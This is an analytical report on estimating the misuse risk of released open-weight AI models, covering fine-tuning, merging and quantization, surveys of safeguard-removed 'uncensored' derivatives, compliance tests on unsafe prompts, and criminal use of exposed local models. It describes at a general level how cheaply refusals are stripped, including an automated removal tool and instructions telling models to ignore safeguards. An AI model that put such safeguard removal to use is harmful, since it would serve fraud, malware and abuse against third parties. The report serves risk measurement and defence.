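# Estimating the risk when many people modify the same released AI model weights

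## What it means to modify released weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all published such models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, study it and change it. Some people adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected, while others remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot see who is making these changes, so estimating the risk of a release means estimating what a large number of mostly anonymous people will do with the weights.

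### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, likens the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. During training, a program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the model's outputs improve.

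AI models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A trained model is stored as a file, and one with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A release often includes little besides the weights file. Developers tend to keep the training data and training code private, which is why specialists speak of open weights rather than open source. Modifiers (the people and groups who change released weights, whether or not they publish the result) can work without the data and code because they start from a model that already works. Access to a working model also explains the benefits of release. A clinic can run a model without sending its records to an outside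 company, and a university with a small budget can adapt one to a minority language.

The tendency to refuse harmful requests also comes from training, so it too sits in the weights, where a modifier can get at it.

### The kinds of modification

A derivative is a model made from released weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted a model as derived if it started from another model's weights and was then trained further, compressed or merged, but not if it borrowed only the design. Derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees of models on Hugging Face, a leading platform for publishing and downloading models, and found sprawling lineages of very different sizes.

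Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, has four labels for how a derivative relates to its parent model: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the modifier chooses. It can teach the model a style, a subject or a task. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight, so the hardware has to hold the whole model plus the working memory of training. For a model with a trillion weights, the model alone takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Training an adapter takes much less memory, because the modifier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adapters are compact enough to suit small devices.

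Merging combines existing models, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average of their corresponding weights. Averaging involves no training, so it mainly requires memory and disk space. The merged model can have skills from several of the original models, but it can also inherit weakened safeguards from one of them.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35, usually with some loss of quality. Hugging Face suggests that uploaders publish such versions for users with limited computing power and document how performance differs. When someone compresses or converts an existing derivative and posts it again, they create a repackaged copy that is easier to run but otherwise behaves much the same. A survey that counts repackaged copies as new models will overstate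 how much people modify models, but it can still help show how easy the models are to get.

Removing refusals is an aim rather than a technique, so it has no label among the four. Modifiers can achieve it through further training, merging or direct changes to the weights. The resulting safeguard-removed model, often advertised as "uncensored", answers requests that the original would have refused. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so if the original could not produce working malware even when it did not refuse, the safeguard-removed version probably cannot either. Malicious fine-tuning is a broader term that also covers training meant to raise a model's dangerous capabilities. Such training requires suitable data, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this requirement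 would be.

Refusals have become cheap to remove. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing, one of several similar results cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In 2026 the head of an AI security company told NPR that work that once required a senior specialist could now be done with a laptop costing about $400. Casper and colleagues think that even the safeguards of models built to withstand thousands of steps of hostile training may be undone in minutes for tens of dollars. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026) reports that researchers led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI successfully tampered with all 21 leading open-weight models they tested. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards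 by accident.

The largest models are harder to change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. It concludes that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is only partly reassuring, because once one modifier has fine-tuned a model and shared it, everyone else can download the result and needs only the hardware, owned or rented, to run it.

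### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published four months later. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw it.

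A hosting platform can stop many casual users by deleting a model's page, but copies remain on private disks and other sites, and anyone who has one can post it again. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes how safeguard-removed models stay available after the original maker's page is gone because other people have repackaged them under separate accounts and in different formats. Copies also cross borders easily, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

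Supporters of release accept that it is irreversible. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI developer Thinking Machines concedes this while calling safe open-weight models public goods. A developer can keep a model closed now and release it later, but cannot undo a release.

### What the developer gives up

With a closed model, every request passes through servers that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can check who the customer is, screen requests and answers with separate filtering software, look for patterns of abuse, ban an account, and fix a fault for all users at once. All of these measures require control over access to the model.

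Users run a released model on their own or rented machines, so the original developer can't see what they do with it and has no account to ban. The developer may publish filters with the weights, but users can leave them off. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and someone misusing the old version has good reason to keep it.

Closed models are not secure either. Users trick them into giving forbidden answers, and Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The difference is that a closed model's developer can shut off the service or patch the fault once somebody notices.

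When nobody can track a model's users, risk is harder to estimate and enforcement is harder too. A company that runs a closed model can count its users and sample their requests, but nobody has that information for released weights. Analysts have to rely on published derivatives, public software and reported incidents, which miss anyone who modifies a model privately. Researchers are developing hidden marks to trace a derivative to its source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists making these marks survive modification as an open problem.

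### The basic risk equation

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from four quantities. The same four will do for most kinds of deliberate misuse:

$$H = N \times a \times p \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of actors, *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. Their product, *H*, is the expected harm, which is the average harm per year with each outcome weighted by its probability.

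In a hypothetical fraud, 1,000 people each make two attempts a year without any new model. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000, so the fraud causes 20 successes and $1 million of harm a year. Then a developer releases a model that happens to help. The number of fraudsters rises to 1,200, each makes 2.5 attempts a year, and 1.5% of attempts succeed. The loss per success is still $50,000. There are now 3,000 attempts a year, which lead to 45 successes and $2.25 million of harm.

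The difference, $1.25 million a year, is the release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same subtraction and also holds harm per success fixed in its main calculation. In the example, the harm more than doubled even though no single quantity rose by more than half, because the increases multiply. Marginal risk depends just as much on the baseline. If an equally helpful model had already been available, the same release might have added almost no risk.

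Much of developers' testing measures uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the damage done, that comes from using a model. Uplift tests help estimate *p* and *h*, but not how many people will try or how often, which are hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each quantity in one attack scenario, the answers about actors, attempts and damage varied far more than the answers about probabilities. Part of this difference may be an artefact of probabilities being capped at 1, unlike the number of actors.

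Multiplying averages can also underestimate the total when the people who try most often are the most likely to succeed. Suppose that ten of the original 1,000 fraudsters are experts who always succeed, and the other 990 never do. The average chance of success per person is still 1%. If the experts try 20 times a year and everyone else tries twice, the experts commit 200 frauds, but multiplying the averages gives about 22. Dividing the actors into groups, applying the equation to each group, and adding the results avoids this error.

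### Two ways of judging a release

Analysts disagree about whether to judge a release by the most harm that the most capable plausible attacker could do with it (the worst-actor framing) or by the harm expected from everyone who might use or modify it, weighted by number, intention and competence (the population framing). Tse and colleagues draw on both framings, and want developers to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible and to reason about the distribution of variants that other people might produce.

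Two more hypothetical releases produce the same expected harm, $10 million a year, in different ways. The first enables a single expert team to mount one attack a year, with a 1% chance of success and $1 billion of damage if it works. The second helps 10,000 people each attempt one small fraud a year. One in ten attempts succeeds and costs the victim $10,000.

The expert team and the 10,000 fraudsters call for very different responses. To defend against the expert team, a government needs a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might attack, with what resources, by what steps and to what end. It can then guard the likely target or press the developer to withhold the model. Catching any one of the 10,000 fraudsters barely changes the total amount of fraud, so it makes more sense for banks to delay suspicious payments.

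The fraud estimate is also much easier to check than the attack estimate. The frauds produce about 1,000 victims a year, so an analyst can compare the forecast with the complaints within months. The attack has a 90% chance of never succeeding in ten years, so a decade without a success would hardly help an analyst tell whether the true chance was 1% or 0.1% a year.

Somebody who cares only about expected harm should be indifferent between these two releases. Many people would not be, and they could reasonably prefer either one, depending on whether they fear a single ruinous loss more than steady smaller losses. Real releases seldom offer such a clear choice, because the expert team and the crowd get the same file at once. If the team removes the model's refusals and posts the result, the 10,000 can download it that afternoon.

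## How many people modify models, and what the surveys count

The number of actors should be the easiest quantity in the risk equation to measure, because publishing a derivative leaves a public record. Several groups have counted these records, and their totals range from about a thousand to several hundred thousand, mainly because they counted different things.

### Derivatives of every kind

Hugging Face hosted 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million by the end of July, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news story about the platform's August report. The net gain was about 2,500 models a day. A large share of the hosted models derive from a few popular families. The August report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and 82,506 of Google's models. Uploaders were adding 180 to 210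 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a story about the platform's autumn report.

In August, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* treats this as an overstatement, and it may be one. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included. The second number is loose because uploaders can add a tag for many reasons. Some of the gap between Alibaba's figure and these counts could come from different definitions. Hugging Face also doesn't count models published on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting platform.

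Most of this activity is small-scale adaptation. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on the platform, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 70% are adapters, 21% are fine-tunes and 7% are quantized versions. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has 38,823 derivatives, and 97% of those are adapters. The table also shows zero merges for all 20 organisations in it, which can't be right, since merging is common; the column was presumably left unfilled.

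It is unclear how many people made all these derivatives. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, but most of them probably never publish a model. 凤凰网 reports that programs identifying themselves as AI agents created about one in seven of the platform's new repositories in September 2026. (A repository is the page and folder where an uploader keeps a model, a dataset or an application.) A person presumably started each agent, but one person can run many.

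Download counts are a better guide to which models people want. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. This removes many automatic repeats, but someone who fetches the same model on five different days still counts five times. The study then dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which cut the sample from 1.88 million models to 851,000. The dropped models were more than half of the total but had only 2.4% of all downloads.

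Automatic downloads still inflated some counts. One widely used program for running models downloads a small, outdated model whenever its developers test their code, so the model looks popular although hardly anyone uses it. The study's main analysis therefore counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. It treats even these only as a proxy for attention and reuse, since they don't show what anybody did with the file.

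These statistics are easy to misreport. The study found that 49.6% of downloads went to 2,875 models, which it chose by taking the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Hugging Face attributes the same 49.6% to just 200 models, apparently because it left out the words "of each week". The platform's August report put 85.6% of models below 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more, half as many as the study had found a year earlier. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so unless the platform lost hundreds of thousands of such models, the two must define a download differently.

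How much the long tail of unpopular models matters to a risk estimate depends on the framing. An analyst can nearly ignore a model with 30 downloads under the population framing, but that would be a mistake under the worst-actor framing because one of those downloads might be the attacker's.

### The derivatives with their safeguards removed

Most derivatives have nothing to do with misuse. 10a Labs tried to count the ones that might. It searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 more that do so only in context, along with Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidate repositories into five classes: original safeguard-removed models, repackaged copies, merges, malicious datasets and false positives.

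GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates. The remaining 12,360 repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. The platform had around 2.5 million public models at the time, so about one in 200 was a safeguard-removed model or a copy of one.

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, an average of 3.3 each. Of these accounts, 61% published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the total, or about 49 each. If people who make other kinds of derivative are about as productive on average, the 151,448 Qwen derivatives would come from about 46,000 accounts. This crude extrapolation gives an idea of how small the group removing safeguards is compared with the general population of modifiers.

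Repackaging is more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts did some of it, but three of them made 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public and describes itself as a team. Another says it belongs to the same team. Only 6% of its output consists of safeguard-removed models because it converts nearly everything it comes across, so its repackaging of those models has little to do with intent.

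The average original has 2.4 repackaged copies. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that producer the average drops below two.

Production rose sharply in November 2025, after somebody released a tool that automates the removal of refusals. Modifiers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. 10a Labs attributes 55.5% of November's originals to the tool, and 54% of those in the first quarter of 2026. Subtracting 54% of the 338 leaves about 155 a month, well above the earlier 89, so the attributed originals don't account for the whole increase. Some of the remainder may also have been made with the tool, since 21% of all originals show no sign of the technique used. Production may also have been rising before the release, in which case comparing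 it with a 22-month average makes the jump look steeper than it was.

The number of producers grew nearly as fast as the number of models, from about 640 accounts to 1,055. An average of 29 new producers appeared each month before the tool and 92 after it, so the extra models did not come only from a few enthusiasts working faster. Newcomers who used the tool were also more likely to publish more than one model. About half of them published just one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. The survey's most useful finding for the risk equation is that the number of people who can do something is not fixed, and convenient software can triple the rate at which new people start doing it.

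Both modifiers and the people who copy their models prefer small models. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the entries because they run on ordinary laptops and graphics cards. Both groups also choose whichever models are popular. Models derived from Chinese models rose from 1% of new entries in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, while Qwen was becoming the standard starting point for modifiers of all kinds.

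### What people build with them

To get closer to actual use, 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub. Of 44,705 candidate repositories, 1,643 were applications that include, recommend or default to a safeguard-removed model. General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

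The 25% figure needs careful interpretation. The malicious class covers software for hacking, fraud and malware, but also software for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a broad phrase. The classification seems to have had no class for harmless applications, so a private diary assistant and a dubious scraping tool could both be labelled "ambiguous". GPT-5 classified the projects from their developers' own descriptions, which may be misleading. People who give their software a sinister name may be showing off, and a competent criminal has good reason to describe a phishing kit as a marketing tool, or not to publish it at all.

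New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth started in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links the growth to a registry that lets developers install a model with a single command. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mention that registry, compared with 14% that mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of safeguard-removed models, available in the registry by default, powers 30% of the applications. Ease of installation, rather than the number of available models, appears to have limited what people built. If so, the 338 new originals a month may do very little to increase use, let alone harm.

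### Do these models really comply?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for 18 keywords and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, up to September 9, 2025. Because a label doesn't prove that a model's refusals are gone, the study also gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and, for comparison, five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. On requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, compliance was almost zero for the unmodified models and more than 75% for the modified ones.

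Model size made no consistent difference. One model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth, above several larger ones. The five unmodified models also varied, and one of them complied with 39% of the prompts.

GPT-5 also did the grading here. Sokhansanj checked it by grading 300 responses by hand, and the two agreed on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases. That is good evidence for the compliance rates of these 25 models. It doesn't show how accurate GPT-5's unchecked work was in the other survey, where the task was to decide from a repository's description whether the repository belonged on the list.

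The test counted partial compliance as compliance, and its prompts followed European and Chinese regulation as well as ordinary ideas of danger, so the 80% doesn't measure only full compliance with dangerous requests. One prompt is a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is a crime to publish in some places but acceptable in others. Also, 18 of the 20 modified models have names that indicate their safeguards are missing. Their compliance rate shouldn't be applied to all 8,608 repositories, because one of the 18 keywords was "roleplay", and a model trained to play a pirate or a girlfriend may refuse to discuss explosives as often as its parent model did.

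### Four different units

The surveys disagree less than their totals suggest, because they count different things. Anyone who wants a number for the risk equation first has to decide which of the following it should count.

| Unit | Published figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 12,360 (10a Labs); 8,608 (Sokhansanj) | How many hold the same model |
| Distinct models | At most 3,471 originals (10a Labs) | How many differ in what they can do |
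| People | 1,055 producing and 1,011 repackaging accounts (10a Labs); 1,303 accounts of both sorts (Sokhansanj) | How many people share an account, or run several |
| Harmful uses | None; the nearest is 411 applications classed as malicious (10a Labs) | Whether anybody used them, and on whom |

The two repository totals differ partly because the searches covered different dates and used different filters. Sokhansanj stopped collecting two months before the automated tool appeared, so missed the surge, but included models from 2023, which 10a Labs left out. Sokhansanj checked that each repository held a model that generates text and kept the doubtful cases, but did not separately check that anyone had removed a safeguard. If 30% of Sokhansanj's list were false positives, as in the 10a Labs search, about 6,000 repositories would remain. The true share of false positives could be higher or lower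 because the two searches used different terms.

Some models on these lists never had safeguards to remove. The first stage of training a language model produces a base model, which continues text and has no trained tendency to refuse. Companies often publish the base model alongside the finished assistant. A modifier can train the base model on conversations that contain no refusals and call the result "uncensored", and a keyword search will find it. Neither survey reports such models separately. They belong in a count of compliant models in circulation, but not in an estimate of how often people defeat safeguards.

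Even among 3,471 distinct originals, different models can pose the same danger. If 50 people remove the refusals from the same 8-billion-weight model, the resulting 50 models can do roughly the same things. After the first, each new model adds at most some convenience, and by the fiftieth the addition is almost nothing.

The number of accounts can understate or overstate the number of people. A community of about 4,000 members runs one of the larger repackaging accounts, and a single person can register several accounts. About 24% of the producers also repackage, so the two groups in the survey contain around 1,800 distinct accounts rather than 2,066. The survey also covers only accounts that publish, so it leaves out everyone who downloads a safeguard-removed model and uses it unchanged, and those are the people who matter for most kinds of harm.

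Download counts don't show how many people are involved. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole list, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the list's downloads. Each download is a file transfer, so a person who rents a new server each day may download the same file each day. One download can also serve many people. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model with its safeguards removed and sells access to it. It also found 110 applications with links to Telegram, a messaging service where people can use a model without knowing anything about weights.

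Researchers also confuse units when they cite each other. The abstract of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* says the top 5% of accounts had over 60% of downloads, but the body says the top five accounts did. The body must be right, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone had 85.8% of downloads. 10a Labs repeats the 5% figure and reports the share as one of models instead of downloads.

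### How wrong could the counts be?

10a Labs says it measured neither the precision of its search (the share of listed items that belong on the list) nor its recall (the share of all items that belong on the list that the search found). GPT-5 discarded 30.3% of the candidates, which shows that the keywords caught a lot of irrelevant material. That figure doesn't measure how well GPT-5 filtered the candidates or how many errors remain in the list.

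Precision would be cheap to check. Suppose that a researcher picks *n* entries at random, examines each by hand and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of wrong entries is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the rule of three: after *n* checks with no failures, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If 300 random entries from the list of 12,360 all proved correct, the researcher could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the entries, about 120, were wrong. It would take one person a week or so.

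Recall is much harder to estimate. Suppose the researcher instead tests 300 random models that the search did not return and finds that none has had its safeguards removed. By the same rule, the upper bound is again 1%, but 1% of 2.5 million models is 25,000, twice as many as the survey found. To show that the search missed fewer than 1,250, the researcher would need to test 6,000 models and find none with safeguards removed. Each test would have to examine how the model behaves, because a modifier who avoids the usual keywords is unlikely to mention the missing safeguards elsewhere on the page. Restricting the sample to fine-tuned language models would help, since models such as speech recognisers do not need this test.

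By the same rule, if an analyst could follow 1,000 randomly chosen modifiers for a year and found that none attempted serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Among 46,000 accounts, that would be 138 people a year.

Surveys of Hugging Face miss people who never publish there. 10a Labs says its survey leaves out ModelScope, the Chinese code-sharing site Gitee, private repositories, models on people's own servers and direct downloads. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per query, which cut off some of the searches in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Sokhansanj is less worried, arguing that other platforms are much less popular and that the Chinese government regulates models with their safeguards removed on ModelScope. That's a fair argument about hobbyists, who want an audience and so use popular platforms, but a weak one about anybody planning a crime, who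 gains nothing from publishing a model and can modify one at home in an afternoon.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

There is a standard way to estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists of it. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the lake they caught the first time. With lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries, of which *m* appear on both, the estimated population is

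$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If one survey lists 1,000 models and another lists 800, with 400 on both, the first list includes half of the second. It presumably includes half of all models too, so there are about 2,000 in total. The two lists together contain 1,400 different models, which leaves about 600 on neither list.

Applying this method to the two surveys of safeguard-removed models would probably give a result that is much too low. Sokhansanj published the underlying data, so a researcher with access to both lists could match the repositories by name for January 2024 to September 2025, when the two collection periods overlap.

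The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect a model's chance of being on the other. Here it has a large effect, because both surveys searched the same platform for many of the same words. A model with "uncensored" in its name is likely to be on both lists, and a model with a bland name is likely to be on neither. Suppose there are 10,000 safeguard-removed models, of which 2,000 carry an obvious label, and each survey finds a random half of the labelled ones and none of the others. The lists would have 1,000 entries each and share about 500, so the formula would give about 2,000. That matches the number of labelled models but is only a fifth of the true total, and the researcher couldn't detect the error from the data.

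Other flaws raise the estimated population by shrinking the overlap between the two surveys. This happens when one survey kept a role-play model that the other rejected, or when a repository disappeared between the two searches. These errors might partly cancel the first one, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel it exactly.

A useful second list would have to come from a different kind of search. Lin and colleagues, whom 10a Labs cites on criminal use, identified about 11,000 safeguard-removed models by training a program on the connections between models. This method might catch some models that a keyword search misses, but the program was trained on a small set of known examples, so it may miss some of the same kinds of model. Testing the behaviour of randomly chosen derivatives, whatever their names, would be slower but better.

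For risk estimation, the best second list might come from investigators. When the police or a security company recover the model that an offender used, someone could check whether it was on the public lists. If 30 out of 40 recovered models were, the surveys would cover roughly three-quarters of the models used by offenders who get caught. We would still know little about offenders who are never caught, but this would be the first such figure based on harm instead of uploads, and it could include models that their makers never published.

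## What modifiers and their users intend, and what they can do

To estimate risk, an analyst needs to know how many people modify models, what those people want, and what they are able to do. Intent mostly determines how many people attempt harm and how often, while competence mostly determines whether an attempt succeeds and how much damage it does. The two need separate estimates because plenty of people have the intent to cause harm or the skill to do it, but not both.

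### Placing people on two scales

Modifiers and users range from people who want to prevent harm, to people who don't care, to people who would hurt one victim for money or gratification, to a very few who want mass casualties. Their competence is harder to rank on a single scale because skill with models is separate from skill at the harmful activity. For example, a virologist may never have trained a model, and a machine learning engineer probably doesn't know how to launder money. The placements below are rough judgements, and individuals vary a lot within each group.

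| Group | Usual intention | Skill with models | Skill at causing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Finding and fixing weaknesses | Medium to high | Depends on the field |
| Hobbyists | Curiosity, entertainment, dislike of refusals | Low to medium | Usually low |
| Commercial services | Profit, often with little interest in what customers do | Medium to high | Left to the customers |
| People who weaken safeguards by accident | Harmless | Anything | Irrelevant |
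| Petty criminals | Money, sexual gratification, revenge | Low | Low to medium |
| Organised groups | Profit or ideology | Mostly medium | Medium to high |
| States | Espionage, sabotage, influence | High | High |

Tse and colleagues divide actors into four tiers, using only skill and resources with models:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on whatever ready-made software and published tricks they can find.
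- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it, meaning software that lets the model carry out tasks by itself.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

The framework's main point about these tiers is that their interactions matter more than any single tier, because people in a skilled tier can supply modified models to people in an unskilled one. An estimate that counted only the malicious people able to modify a model themselves would therefore be too low.

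### Weakening safeguards by accident

Some modifiers weaken safeguards without meaning to, and Tse and colleagues note that even training on commonly used datasets can do this. A plausible reason is that the training changes some of the weights that produce refusals, while the new examples contain few refusals to reinforce that behavior.

People who weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it could easily outnumber those who do it deliberately. If one in 40 of the roughly 46,000 accounts that may be publishing Qwen derivatives did so unknowingly, that would be about 1,150 accounts, slightly more than the 1,055 that 10a Labs found publishing safeguard-removed models. Keyword searches can't find these modifiers, because they won't mention a change they don't know about.

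Accidental weakening of safeguards hardly matters under the worst-actor framing, since a capable attacker can remove them anyway. It matters more to the customers of a small company whose homework assistant starts answering questions about self-harm that the original model would have handled carefully. It is also the easiest kind of weakening to fix, because the company would want to know about it and would probably run a safety test if somebody provided one.

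### Following the models to their users

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to trace models without safeguards from Hugging Face to the people who use them. They collected 17,104 text models, 15,732 of them by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored". Their program classified 11,598 of the models, or 68%, as lacking safeguards. Because most of the sample came from those searches, this share can't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole.

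To train the program, the researchers built a network of models and training datasets, linking two whenever one had been made from the other. They labelled 1,218 models as lacking safeguards, 1,218 as having them, and 171 datasets, then trained the program to predict the labels of the rest from their descriptions and their neighbours in the network. If a model's page doesn't mention refusals but lists a collection of toxic text as training data, the program can infer that the model probably lacks safeguards.

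On labelled models held back from training, the program was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. The 98.9% figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the labels came from descriptions and the models labelled as safe came from companies and other official organisations. The program could have scored well partly by distinguishing institutions from hobbyists.

Testing how the models behave gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful prompts to 106 models and confirmed that all 84 classified as lacking safeguards did lack them. By the rule of three, 84 checks without a failure would put the error rate below about 3.6%, or roughly 410 of the 11,598 models. But the team picked only 48 of the 106 at random, 12 for each of four ways of making a derivative. The other 58 were parents of those models, so at least 36 of the 84 were not random picks. With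 48 checks the bound rises to about 6%, or 725 models, and even that is only approximate because compressed models made up a quarter of the random picks but three-quarters of the full list.

The 84 models still refused fairly often. On average they answered 69% of the prompts, compared with 23% for the 22 models with safeguards. They answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of requests for adult content, which is odd because many of their makers advertise them for sexual role-play.

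Most of the models on the list inherited their lack of safeguards. Compression produced 8,647 of the 11,598 models, and compressed models answered 68% of the prompts, close to their parents' 72%. Models made by further training answered 78%, compared with 21% for their parents. The 2,951 models not made by compression are close in number to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted, though the two surveys cover different periods.

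The definition also includes models that never had safeguards. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper filtering and ethical protections, so their most downloaded entry is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, with nearly 20 million downloads. Five base models in their top ten account for about 50 million of the list's 179 million downloads. Many people who downloaded these base models were presumably building ordinary products.

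Modifiers' tags and descriptions suggest that they intend their models mainly for sex and entertainment. From these, the researchers linked 3,446 models to sexual or otherwise adult role-play and 413 to offensive cybersecurity, with some models in several categories. Applications built on the models seem to have similar uses. Of 52 web services that ran on at least one of the models, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, of whom 183 said in its discussion forum that they had paid for membership.

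Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for role-play or storytelling. The share in the 10a Labs survey was 25%, but the two surveys defined "malicious" differently, so I wouldn't read the gap as a change in behaviour over time.

The researchers' search of three underground criminal forums produced much less. Among 16,106 listings, they identified 32 that involved these models. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free local substitute for paid criminal chatbots and recommended models to use. Those 12 listings are direct evidence that skilled users supply unskilled ones, but they don't show how many readers followed the instructions or committed a crime afterwards.

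Lin and colleagues also found 1,670 of their models on ModelScope. That weakens Sokhansanj's argument that Chinese regulation makes the platform safe to leave out of a survey, though some of the 1,670 may be ordinary base models.

### Text models in criminal hands

A figure can measure how available a model is, how often people try to misuse it, or how much harm they do. People often quote figures for availability as if they measured harm. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, shows how this happens. Over 293 days, the companies scanned the internet for computers running a popular program for local models and found 175,108 that strangers could reach, which owners can allow by changing a single setting. At least 201 of these computers, about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number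 is higher because the scan could read only some of the instructions.

Most of the owners in the survey are potential victims, since anyone who finds one of their computers can use its model for free while the owner pays for the electricity. The survey measures only availability, but the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for crimes such as phishing and child abuse imagery. A SentinelOne research director told reporters, in a story carried by LexisNexis, that people were using the capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal", but the scan didn't measure the share of each.

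Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports a later case of actual misuse, in which attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The attackers didn't need to know how to modify models, because they used other people's.

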